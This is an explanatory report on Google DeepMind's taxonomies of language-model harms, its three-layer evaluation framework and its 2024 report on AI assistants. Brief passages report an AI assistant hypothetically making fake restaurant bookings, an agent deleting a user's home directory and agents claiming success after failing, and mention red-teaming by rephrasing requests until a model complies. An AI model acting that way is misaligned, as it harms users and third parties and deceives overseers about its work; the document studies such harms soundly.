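# Google DeepMind's sociotechnical work on AI harms: the taxonomies, the evaluation framework and the report on AI assistants

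## Who did this work, and what does "sociotechnical" mean?

Since 2021 a group of researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has studied how AI systems can harm people and how developers might detect those harms in time. The group includes philosophers, social scientists and machine-learning researchers. They have published a list of the harms that language models can cause, a framework for evaluating those harms, and a book-length report on the ethics of AI assistants. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text which words tend to follow others, and can then write text. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini run on language models.

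The researchers call their approach sociotechnical. In their view, an AI system includes both the technology and the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it, and no one can show that the system is safe by examining the technology alone.

### The publications, 2021 to 2024

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind released three papers on language models. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) summarised them for general readers in *Language modelling at scale*. One paper described Gopher, a new model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Another described a way of training models with less energy. The third, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks of such models. The summary also included some of Gopher's failures. For instance, when asked who had won the 2021 women's US Open, Gopher gave a wrong answer and denied being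 unsure.

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) followed with a shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which sorted the risks into six areas. They presented it in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. A taxonomy of harms lists the ways a technology can hurt people, grouped by a stated principle.

In the 2021 summary, Rae and colleagues also wrote that existing tests could not assess some important risks, such as a model stating something false and people believing it. To measure that risk, researchers would have to study the people as well as the model. The group took up this problem next. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework with three layers of evaluation: the system itself, the people who use it, and society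 at large.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* came out in April 2024. It defines an advanced AI assistant as an AI agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. The report has 57 authors and some 200 pages, plus another 50 of citations, according to Hendrix (2024), *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, an interview with two of the authors. Many of the authors worked across Google. Others came from the universities of Oxford, Edinburgh and Delft, from University College London, and from a think tank at Georgetown University. On 14 May 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's annual conference that assistants of this kind were central to its plans, so many of the authors were writing about the risks of something their employer wanted to build.

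### The authors

Six people co-wrote both the 2022 taxonomy and the 2023 framework: Laura Weidinger, Maribeth Rauh, Conor Griffin, Lisa Anne Hendricks, William Isaac and Iason Gabriel. The taxonomy has 23 authors, three of whom also listed a university affiliation. The framework has 13, all at Google DeepMind (the laboratory's name since 2023), including newcomers Arianna Manzini and Verena Rieser.

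Weidinger is the first author of both papers. According to the biography for her 2024 talk *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, she was then a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind and had previously worked in cognitive science and as a policy adviser in the UK and the EU. Her current position is less certain, because in a May 2026 copy of her personal website she calls herself a "Responsible AI Researcher & Speaker" and names no employer. In her *Selected Research*, she also lists contributions to the models Gopher and Gemini and to Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot.

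Gabriel is a philosopher. He took his doctorate in political philosophy at Oxford, taught there, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, according to *Iason Gabriel*, a profile by MINT Lab, a research group he is affiliated with. He is still at Google DeepMind. The 2026–27 programme of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* lists him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist and leader of the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team.

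Isaac holds a doctorate in political science and joined DeepMind's Ethics and Society Team to work on fairness and the governance of AI, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *William Isaac*. He advised the group, a non-profit organisation, until 2025. Rieser, whose background is technical, has spent over two decades on dialogue systems and software that generates language, and she founded a team at Google DeepMind that works on making models safe and usable for diverse communities, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Research Scientist at Google DeepMind*.

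These people never formed a single department. Rae and colleagues credited the 2021 papers jointly to the laboratory's Language, Deep Learning, Ethics and Safety teams. Google has also moved its responsibility staff more than once. In April 2024 it transferred Google Research's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that this would put them closer to where colleagues build the models.

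In August 2026, Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. The team's work includes studying the psychological effects of chatbots on their users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item based on Wall Street Journal reporting. In the same account, Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams together puts them in a better position to shape safety across its products. It is unclear how many of the authors named above belonged to the team.

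### What "sociotechnical" means

It takes people as well as machines to make an AI system do what its designers intended. Weidinger and colleagues therefore argued in their 2023 paper that developers can't assess safety by examining only the technical parts, such as the training data, the design of the model and the way it picks its words. Doing so leaves out other factors that help determine whether anyone is harmed, an omission that earlier researchers had called a sociotechnical gap.

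Much of the reasoning comes from system safety, a school of safety engineering that the 2023 paper takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Older safety engineering developed in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. Engineers divided a plant or process into parts, assessed how each part might fail, and combined the results to assess the whole. This works well enough when the parts interact in only limited ways. It fails in systems where software and people can affect one another in many ways, because interactions between parts can cause an accident even if every part works as specified.

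Financial markets have had accidents of this kind. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh who co-wrote the 2024 report, reminded Hendrix of the "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and destabilised markets very quickly. Each program may have been doing what its owner wanted, so an engineer who tested them one at a time could have passed them all.

With language models, the output is the part that testers most often examine alone, which can lead them to miss how its effects depend on context. Suppose a chatbot writes that the white mushrooms under the oak tree are safe to eat once boiled. The sentence serves its purpose if a novelist asked for dialogue in which a careless uncle poisons the family, but it could kill someone who is gathering mushrooms for supper. A tester who checks only whether the statement is true will mark it false in both cases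 and miss the difference, which lies in who asked, for what purpose, and with what reason to believe the answer.

Weidinger and colleagues made the same point about misinformation in general. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on the setting, the reader, and details such as whether the application clearly labels AI-generated content. Whether many false statements together damage public trust depends on broader social conditions, including people's expectations about shared information and the existence of institutions that check facts. Weidinger and colleagues still called tests of models in isolation critical, but insufficient, because the results are an early sign of possible harm that must then be put in context.

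The authors held that the interactions between a system and its users, however complex, often remain within the developer's control. They therefore did not accept that a developer could leave harms that depend on the setting to whoever controls that setting. Studying people is also much more expensive than running a fixed set of questions through a model. Weidinger listed some of the difficulties as open problems in the abstract of her 2024 talk, including the trade-off between accuracy and cost, and how to find representative participants and obtain proper consent.

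### Responsible innovation

The group's other main source is responsible innovation, a tradition concerned with what developers owe the public and when. As Weidinger and colleagues describe it in the 2022 taxonomy, people who develop a technology should anticipate, reflect on and evaluate its benefits and risks, involve a range of perspectives and communities as they do so, and act on what they learn. A company that waits until its product injures people before fixing it has not met this standard, even if the fixes are good. The taxonomy therefore covers risks that nobody had yet documented in a language model as well as those that researchers had already observed.

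System safety and responsible innovation are partly in tension. Foresight is most useful before a product exists, when the design is still easy to change, but studying context requires a product with real users in a real setting. The 2022 taxonomy leaned towards foresight. With the exception of general-purpose conversational systems, it covered only what it called raw language models and set aside risks that depend on a particular application, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy. The 2023 framework focused on context. The 2024 report tried to do both by describing in detail how people might live with assistants that mostly did not yet exist.

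### Between "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Around 2020, researchers who worried about AI tended to belong to one of two camps. People in "AI ethics" studied harms that were already happening, such as software that treated some groups worse than others, invasions of privacy, and the working conditions of people who label training data. People in "AI safety" worried that humans might lose control of far more capable future systems. Gabriel described this second concern to Hendrix as a fear of building systems that did not respond properly to human instructions or intentions, possibly with disastrous results. Getting AI systems to follow instructions therefore became a major goal of safety research. The field calls the wider problem of making a system act on the right goals and values "alignment".

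Safety researchers also developed scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check unaided. In one method, debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. An oversight experiment is a controlled study of how well human or model judges reach correct verdicts on AI output with a given kind of help.

Weidinger and colleagues began closer to the ethics camp, at least in their choice of subject. The first risk area in their taxonomy is discrimination, hate speech and exclusion, and they referred readers to other publications for superintelligence and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people across most intellectual work). But the camps overlapped within DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the taxonomy, had argued in a 2019 essay with Amanda Askell that AI safety needs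 social scientists. Rae and colleagues, in the post that introduced the taxonomy, also called debate and two related methods critical areas to explore.

The company's review bodies still partly reflected the old division. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against Google's AI principles, and a separate AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory.

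The group's later publications covered topics that the safety camp had regarded as its own. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues used the word "safety" for stereotypes and misinformation as well as for hazardous advanced capabilities, and discussed how "disparate communities" with an interest in the subject might meet. The 2024 report covered alignment, although Hendrix noticed that it hardly mentions AGI. Gabriel argued in the interview that obedience to the user solves only part of the problem. An assistant that acts in the world also affects people who never gave it an instruction, and some of them have rights or interests that conflict with the instruction. Alignment therefore has to take account of many parties, and someone has to decide the limits on what a user may have an assistant do.

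Vallor gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant reserves a table, then makes 50 more bookings under invented names to keep the room empty. It has followed its instructions and the couple get their quiet evening, but the restaurant loses customers and other people can't get a table.

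## Which harms does the language-model taxonomy list, and how was it made?

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) discusses the taxonomy's 21 risks one by one and illustrates most of them with an invented exchange between a user and a model. The 2022 version revises some of the judgements and suggests remedies for each risk that researchers had already observed. Both versions explain how harm comes about in each of the six risk areas.

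### How the researchers drew up the list

The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. According to the 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, it began with workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers from different disciplines. The workshops used horizon scanning, a structured search for problems that have not yet arrived or that few people have noticed. The researchers then reviewed published work to understand each risk better and find any the workshops had missed. They read research on testing language models, as well as gender studies, philosophy, political science, policy papers, news articles and reports by civil society groups. Finally, they grouped the risks by common themes.

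In the 2021 report, the authors described the steps in a different order. They first collected risks from published sources, then added others from their own experience. By either account, the list combines published evidence with the judgement of people at one company. The authors did not say how many workshops they held, how many people attended, or how likely a harm had to be for them to include it, so other researchers can't repeat the exercise to see whether they get the same list.

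### The six risk areas

Several of the mechanisms follow from what a language model computes. The model assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a sequence w of T tokens, it does this one token at a time:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give the text in the training data a high probability. The formula does not depend on whether that text is fair, private or true.

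The first area is discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. Its mechanism is that the model accurately reflects unjust, toxic and oppressive speech in the training data, so it can cause harm by doing its task well. The four risks are stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hateful or offensive language; exclusionary norms, such as defining a family as a married man and woman with children; and lower performance for some languages and social groups. Weidinger and colleagues cited, among other evidence, a test in which GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. Lower performance fits the mechanism less well, because it comes from gaps in the data. For example, more than 80 million people speak Javanese, but nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data in it.

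Information hazards are harms that arise when a model reveals true information that is private or safety-critical, whether the information is in its training data or the model can infer it from that data. The 2021 report lists leaking private information, correctly inferring private information, and leaking or inferring other sensitive information, such as a business secret. In one real case, ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and the company faced a class action and a fine for collecting people's data without consent.

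Misinformation harms arise because the model gives high probabilities to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality statements. Accurate training data would not prevent this. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may also give a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if that sentence is not in its training data. The 2021 authors distinguished between misleading people in general, causing material harm in fields such as medicine or law, and leading users to act unethically or illegally. For the medical risk, they cited a test in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 answered "I think you should" when practitioners asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves.

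In the 2021 version, the authors' evidence on misinformation included a study in which larger models did worse at avoiding false claims. In the 2022 version, they reported that larger models did better on balance at factual questions, but they still expected that size alone would not solve misinformation.

Malicious uses have the simplest mechanism, in which people intentionally use the model to cause harm. They might produce disinformation more cheaply, run more convincing scams, write code for cyberattacks or weapons, or carry out illegitimate surveillance and censorship. In the taxonomy's best-known example, a student published a blog post written by GPT-3 with little or no editing. It reached the top of Hacker News, a site that ranks technology stories, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. This is good evidence that synthetic text can pass as human, but it doesn't show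 that a disinformation campaign would change anyone's mind or save its organisers money. Some experts expected that hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper.

Human-computer interaction harms come from applications that talk with their users. The 2021 report lists three risks. The first is anthropomorphism, where people attribute human traits to a system, which can lead them to rely on it when doing so is unsafe. The second is that a chatbot could exploit a user's trust to obtain private information. In one study, people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. This can happen even when people know they are talking to a chatbot, because they still respond socially to one that seems human. The third is that a product could reinforce stereotypes through the gender or ethnicity it implies. A study of five South Korean voice assistants found that all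 had female voices and described themselves as beautiful.

The sixth area covers environmental and socioeconomic harms. The taxonomy attributes them to language models underpinning widely used applications that benefit some groups more than others. This explains unequal access, greater inequality and worse jobs, and perhaps lost income among artists and writers, but it does little to explain the area's remaining risk, the environmental harm from running models. The authors inferred from two companies' figures that running language models would eventually use more energy than training them. Amazon Web Services attributed 90% of the demand for machine learning in the cloud to running models rather than training them, and Nvidia estimated that running models made up 80–90% of the total workload. The inference is reasonable, but the figures cover machine learning of all kinds, and nobody had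 good data on language models in everyday use.

### "Observed" and "anticipated" risks

The 2022 paper calls a risk observed if researchers already have evidence of it in language models, and anticipated if they have not yet seen it but consider it likely enough to deserve attention. The 2021 report labels 11 risks as observed and 10, including all four malicious uses, as anticipated. The 2022 paper moves disinformation from anticipated to observed and unequal access from observed to anticipated, without explaining either change. It also merges some entries and splits another, so its text has 20 headings, although the authors still counted 21 risks.

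The labels "observed" and "anticipated" are not exact. The 2022 paper lists gendered assistants as an observed risk, based on studies of voice assistants, most of which did not use language models at the time. Its main text describes exploiting users and unequal benefits as anticipated risks, but its summary table cites evidence for both.

"Observed" also doesn't mean that anyone has been hurt. Both risks have that label, but the practitioners who received the advice about suicide were testing the chatbot, while the people whose bank details Lee Luda disclosed really did lose privacy. A reader who wants to know how much harm models have caused has to look at the individual cases.

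### From the origin of a harm to a remedy

The researchers also asked where in a model's development or use each risk begins. They identified six origins: the choice of training data, how well the model avoids revealing what it has memorised, how it learns, how much computing power it needs, what its users intend to do with it, and who can build and use applications. Knowing where a risk begins suggests a place to intervene, but a later intervention may be easier or more reliable.

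A language model can leak private data from its training set. Suppose someone posts a woman's phone number on a public web page without asking her, and a developer copies a large part of the web, including that page, to make a training set. During training the model memorises some passages word for word, and larger models memorise more. Later a user types a harmless request, and the model reproduces the passage with her number. Researchers had seen this behaviour in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples they drew from it were verbatim copies of training text, and some contained phone numbers or email addresses.

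The developer could remove private details from the data before training, but this is hard to do thoroughly with text scraped from the web. Another option is differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much anyone can learn about one individual from the results of a computation on a whole dataset. In training, these methods limit what the model can retain about any one person. By 2022, however, researchers had used them only to fine-tune small language models, that is, to give them additional training for a particular purpose. It was unclear whether the methods would work for training a large model from scratch. The developer can also restrict who uses the finished model and for what. Weidinger and colleagues recommended combining several of these measures.

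The measures on the training data would not protect a woman whose details were never in it. A model could still infer her religion or sexual orientation from her own messages, using patterns learned from other people's writing. To prevent that, the developer would have to stop the model from making such inferences or rule out applications that depend on them. A person might experience a leak from the training data and an inference as the same violation of privacy, but they need different remedies, which is a good argument for sorting harms by cause.

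A remedy for one harm can also make another worse. To make a model less offensive, a developer can use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find toxic passages in the training data and delete them. Such classifiers wrongly flag text from marginalised groups more often than other text, especially text in African American English. If the developer deletes everything they flag, the training data loses harmless examples of how these people write. The model may then produce fewer insults but work less well for the same people. Toxic language and worse performance for some groups are both risks in the taxonomy's first area.

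Blocking subjects outright also has drawbacks. The authors imagined a system that discusses the Cultural Revolution but gives no answer to a prompt about the Holocaust, because that topic often attracts hate speech. People who use it as an encyclopaedia would lose access to important history. More efficient training methods may also fail to save energy, because companies may respond to lower costs by training more or larger models.

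### What the authors left out

The taxonomy covers the risks of operating a language model. It omits most harms that occur earlier, including poor working conditions for the people who label data, ethical problems in computer hardware supply chains, and most of the environmental damage from training. According to the 2022 paper, training the Gopher model alone caused emissions equivalent to 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, comparable to about 300 return passenger journeys between London and New York.

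The authors also excluded models that combine language with images or robotics. They did not assess benefits, so readers can't use the taxonomy to decide whether a model does more harm than good. They acknowledged that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks.

The remaining exclusion was for risks that would require capabilities several years away. For some of these, Weidinger and colleagues referred readers to other work, including a 2021 paper on language agents by Zac Kenton and colleagues. Kenton also co-wrote the taxonomy, which drew on his earlier paper for the idea that a model which gives people false beliefs could cause safety problems later on, and for the concern that a chatbot might steer people without their noticing.

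The list soon became dated because of this exclusion. In 2021 the authors wrote that code produced by language models needed human intervention and curation to run smoothly. AI agents now write code and carry out digital actions for their users, so the excluded risks now exist. The authors had warned that the list was a snapshot and would need updating.

### How the areas changed in 2023

Weidinger and colleagues revised the taxonomy in 2023 to cover systems that generate images, audio and video as well as text. They combined existing taxonomies, including their own, rather than holding new workshops to find risks. They kept six areas, and the detailed version again has 21 entries, though not the same ones.

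| Area in 2022 | Area in 2023 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity | Unfair representation now covers both stereotypes and exclusion |
| Information hazards | Information and safety | Dangerous information, such as how to create a biohazard, has its own entry |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | New entries for loss of trust and for the pollution of public information |
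| Malicious uses | Malicious use | New entry for defamation; no entry for surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity | New entries for using a person's likeness or work without consent; no separate entry for gendered assistants |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | New entry for exploitative data collection and labour |

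The fifth area changed the most. In 2022 it covered harms from conversation with a system, which excluded someone who finds a fake sexual image of herself online but has never spoken to the system that made it. The 2023 area is defined by what a person loses, such as control over her decisions or her likeness, so it can include her. The last row adds the people who label data, whose working conditions the authors had set aside two years earlier. It is harder to understand why surveillance was dropped, since it had been one of the four malicious uses and nothing had made it less plausible.

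### Which anticipated risks have people since reported?

Some of the anticipated risks had already materialised by 2023. In the revised list, the authors marked each example as real or hypothetical. The real examples included criminals imitating a trusted person's voice to commit fraud, a chatbot persuading someone to harm themselves, and creative workers facing lower pay and less secure conditions. The examples of cyberattacks and overreliance were still hypothetical.

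*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more recent list of harms, based on Reddit users' posts instead of expert opinion. Four of the five authors work at Google, and the fifth did the research there as a student. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026, and used one of Google's Gemini models to pick out the 575,000 about harms from AI. The model summarised each post, extracted the main concepts and merged similar ones. It then arranged the 20,000 most common concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

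Most of the ten risks that were only anticipated in 2021 have a counterpart in this list. Its subcategories include financial fraud and impersonation, political disinformation, malware and cyberattacks that people create with AI, imitation of artists' styles, and lost livelihoods. One user saw a tool insert access keys and internal web addresses that apparently came from another customer's system, the kind of leak of sensitive information anticipated in 2021.

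The prediction about job quality has held up well. The 2021 paper suggested that people who work alongside language models might spend more time on monotonous checking of the output. Five years later, employees complained on Reddit that their managers had ordered them to use AI without support, and that combing through unhelpful text made them less productive.

Some of the clearest evidence is for emotional dependence. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Because the peaks coincide with known events, they are better evidence of widespread attachment to a particular system than isolated complaints would be.

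Other matches are weaker. One user had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot as if it were a therapist, then regretted it and feared the conversations would leak. This fits the prediction that people would confide in chatbots, but it doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated the user into doing so. Posts about surveillance describe employers' monitoring software and smart home devices, while the 2021 authors were thinking mainly of mass surveillance and censorship of dissent.

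Rowe and colleagues treated the posts as partial and noisy traces of harm and did not investigate whether the events took place. Some posts express fears about what might happen. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had flagged and found that only 70% were about harms from AI. The study therefore shows which harms people report, but it can't establish how common those harms are.

### How strong are the main objections?

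The taxonomy doesn't estimate how likely or how severe each risk is. It gives little help to a developer who can work on only three of the 21 risks and has to choose among them, since a rude reply and a cyberattack get one entry each. In both versions, the authors agreed that testing a model is not enough and that someone must also decide what counts as safe enough, but they left open who should decide.

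There is a reasonable case for leaving out numerical estimates of risk. The authors pointed out that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. A developer therefore can't infer much about the probability of harm from the error rate without knowing how people use the model. That is a reason to estimate risks separately for each application rather than not at all. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that existing taxonomies identify categories of harm, but that the field lacked a way to document the conditions under which a risk becomes a harm. It proposes short, structured records for particular models and uses. The DeepMind taxonomy works as a checklist of things to investigate, but a developer needs further information to set priorities.

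The categories also overlap. Privacy appears under both information hazards and human-computer interaction, and manipulation under both human-computer interaction and malicious uses. This is partly because the authors used different criteria to define the areas. They defined the first three by what the model produces, the fourth by the user's intention, the fifth by the form of the interaction and the sixth largely by the scale of the effects. An incident can easily meet several of these criteria.

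Overlap between categories matters little to someone looking for possible harms, but it makes incidents harder to count by category. The problem remains even when a list is built from users' own words. Rowe and colleagues had two people check the model's assignment of 60 posts to categories, and the two agreed on only about 72% of the posts. The researchers attributed this partly to unclear posts and partly to blurred boundaries between harms.

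Another objection is that experts inside one company drew up the list, so they might have missed harms that they never experience or avoided harms that embarrass their employer. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Until 2023 the list omitted the treatment of data workers, which includes some of the industry's least attractive practices. But the authors wrote that much of the responsibility for dealing with the risks falls on the organisations that train the models, including their own, and in 2022 they cited Gopher's stereotypes and toxic statements as evidence.

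The first point is more serious because the authors wrote in 2021 that the people best able to recognise a harmful stereotype are often those it affects, and recommended involving them in research. Yet they built the list from workshops with colleagues and from published work. They admitted that it needed more perspectives, and in 2022 they suggested extending it through interviews and case studies.

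The Reddit study offers a partial check on what experts miss, though it does not check DeepMind's list directly. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 in a list from MIT. Two researchers judged that the Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the MIT categories, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3. The 3 missing categories included concentration of power and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The researchers counted the MIT category that includes cyberattacks and weapons development as partly covered, because the Reddit list had cyberattacks but not weapons development. The MIT list had no equivalent for unfair treatment of gig workers by pay algorithms, the burden of adopting AI too early at work, or grief over a discontinued AI companion, all of which appeared in the Reddit list.

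Rowe and colleagues cited DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy as earlier work but did not test it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which presents the MIT list, used that taxonomy as its starting framework but then revised it, so the scores of 13, 8 and 3 do not apply to DeepMind's list.

DeepMind's three versions cover some of the harms in the Reddit findings but not others. The 2023 revision includes emotional dependence and the use of people's work as training data without their consent, but it has no entry for a company withdrawing a system that someone depends on. It also has no specific entry for agents that act without permission, as when one Reddit user returned to the computer to find that an agent had deleted the entire home directory. The nearest match is the 2023 area on human autonomy, whose definition includes systems that escape meaningful human control, but none of its entries describes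 such a case. Other users reported that agents had claimed success when they had failed. Rowe and colleagues argued that existing frameworks, including DeepMind's, assume that people can detect such failures.

Reddit is also an incomplete source. Its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing. Environmental damage and concentration of power rarely come up, partly because individuals can seldom trace them to a particular product. Workshops and literature reviews are better for finding those harms. None of these methods reaches many of the people the 2021 authors most wanted to hear from, such as speakers of languages that the models handle badly.

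## How does the three-layer evaluation framework work?

Developers can use a list of harms to decide what to look for, but they have to evaluate a particular system to find out whether it causes any of them. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed a framework for doing this in three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They defined safety evaluation as measuring an AI system's risk of harm, or its actual effects on people and institutions, and judging the result against a standard.

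### The capability layer

Evaluators at the capability layer examine the AI system and its components in isolation. They may count a chatbot's factual errors, search its training data for private information, or compare its performance in different languages. They can also measure how much energy it uses to answer a request, as an early sign of its environmental effects.

The most common method is benchmarking, scoring a system on a fixed set of tasks with a defined standard of success. Benchmarks are comparatively cheap, so developers can run them repeatedly during training and use them to compare models. Their main weakness is that they often cover less than their names suggest, and a model can score well on one benchmark and badly on another meant to test the same thing. The model may also have seen the answers in its training data.

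In human annotation, people judge outputs against criteria, such as whether an image is violent or a statement is misleading. Researchers usually treat these judgements as the standard for checking automated tests. But people with different backgrounds judge differently, and the annotators a company hires rarely represent the wider population. Researchers often merge several people's labels into one, which can hide that a minority found a text offensive. Paying annotators by the task also rewards rushing, so Weidinger and colleagues suggested paying them for their time instead.

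Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make a system fail. A tester might rephrase a request for dangerous instructions until the system complies. This can reveal failures that no benchmark tests for, but only those the testers have the imagination, knowledge and skill to find. New failures typically emerge after the public gets access.

### The human interaction layer

At the human interaction layer, evaluators study how the system affects people who use or encounter it. It might work well for one group and badly for another, or lead people to trust it too much. Evaluators can also study the annotators who have to look at harmful outputs, and measure how much effort it takes to misuse the system. This work requires human participants. Some researchers had proposed simulating them with AI, but in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues considered such methods too immature to support decisions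 about real systems.

In a behavioural experiment, researchers change one thing and compare how people react. They could give half the participants a chatbot with a human name and voice, give the rest the same answers in plain text, and count how many people in each half follow a piece of bad advice. Controlling the conditions helps researchers identify the cause, but it also makes the setting artificial, so the result may not hold in everyday life. Experiments with few participants can also miss small effects, which matter if millions of people use the system.

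User research examines a particular product by interviewing or surveying its users, watching them work, or comparing two versions of a feature. Researchers often learn that people use a tool in ways its designers never intended. But the findings may not apply to other products, and companies have mostly used this research to improve what they sell and seldom publish studies of risk.

Passive monitoring means observing how people use a system that is already available. Researchers can use it to follow real behaviour over months, such as growing attachment to an AI companion. Its main weakness is that it rarely identifies causes. If heavy users of a companion are lonelier than other people, the companion may have isolated them, or they may have sought it out because they were lonely.

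### The systemic impact layer

At the systemic impact layer, evaluators look for effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. They might study a whole labour market or a single hospital. Some effects appear only when many people use the same technology. For example, if millions of people write with a few similar models, their work may become more alike even though each person is pleased with the result.

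One method is a pilot study or staged release, in which an organisation adopts the system under close observation. Findings from one hospital may not apply to another, and a small trial can mislead researchers about the effects of mass adoption. For example, a shop that uses AI to write better advertisements may take customers from its rivals, but it loses this advantage once the rivals do the same.

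Impact assessments can be done before or after an AI system is released. Before release, assessors work through a set of questions about possible harms. After release, they track indicators such as employment, or interview people who have seen the effects. They struggle to show what the system caused because so much else changes at the same time, and an assessment after release comes too late to prevent the harm it records.

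Researchers use forecasts and simulations to estimate effects in advance. To forecast the effects on jobs, they compare a model's abilities with the tasks in each occupation. The result depends heavily on how they define and measure those abilities. Even a correct estimate of the overlap doesn't show whether a worker will become more productive or lose their job.

### How the layers fit together

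*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for general readers, shows the layers as concentric circles, with capability in the middle and an arrow labelled "context" pointing outwards. Each layer adds information about the circumstances that determine whether a capability leads to harm.

Weidinger and colleagues say that the layers have no order of importance or time, although the drawing could suggest that evaluators should start in the middle and work outwards, or that the outer layers matter more. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once. Before a model exists, for example, one team could inspect the planned training data, another could study why people trust confident-sounding machines, and a third could examine the economic effects of a comparable technology.

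The boundaries between the layers are also gradual. When a red-teamer obtains dangerous instructions from a chatbot, the text is evidence about capability, while the time and effort it took are evidence about human interaction. Outer layers can also influence inner ones. Annotators' opinions reflect their society, and those opinions affect what a model does when a developer trains it on their labels.

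In the framework, capability results are only a proxy for harm. Google DeepMind has accepted a version of this view for the most dangerous capabilities as well. In a post on extreme risks, it acknowledged that model evaluations could miss some risks that depend too heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

### From a risk to a measurement

Evaluators can probe a system without a fixed question, to see what they find. If they have a specific question, they choose a target, operationalise it (turn it into something measurable), measure it and judge the result.

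Suppose evaluators want to test an image generator for bias. They might operationalise bias as the association between gender and occupation, request 1,000 pictures of nurses, and find that 900 appear to show women. To judge that number they need a standard, such as an equal split or the proportion of women among real nurses, and they can't derive that standard from the measurement. Their choice to test gender and occupation was also a value judgement, because it left out how the generator depicts disabled or elderly people.

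The standard also depends on the use, so the same error rate could be acceptable in an application that helps people write fiction but not in one that supplies news. Weidinger and colleagues argued that such standards are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that includes the people at risk.

Harms are difficult to measure because most are latent constructs, which no single test can observe directly. The framework therefore proposes a separate measure for each layer. For dangerous biological information, evaluators could test whether a model produces it, how easily a malicious user can obtain and apply it, and how a new biological hazard based on it might spread.

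A test has validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It lacks internal validity if it captures only part of the concept or something else, and external validity if its results don't hold in new situations. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated the problem with an example from Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues' 2021 audit of stereotype tests. Researchers had measured harmful stereotyping by how strongly a language model associated certain pairs of words, but some of the pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were innocuous.

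An error like this can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a test has 100 word pairs, 60 harmful and 40 harmless, and the score is the number of pairs a model associates. Model A associates 20 of the harmful pairs and all 40 harmless ones, so it scores 60. Model B associates 45 harmful pairs and 5 harmless ones, so it scores 50. With its lower score, Model B appears less biased, although it reproduces more than twice as many harmful stereotypes.

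Later work suggests that there are other errors like the salmon example. The audit also found flaws in StereoSet, a widely used test of stereotypes. Researchers who adapted it into Bangla for *BanStereoSet* (2024) corrected 47 sentences that contained harmless or irrelevant stereotypes and 58 that compared unrelated groups or attributes. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) lists further pitfalls from the audit, including true statements that are treated as stereotypes and examples that name one country when the stereotype concerns a whole continent.

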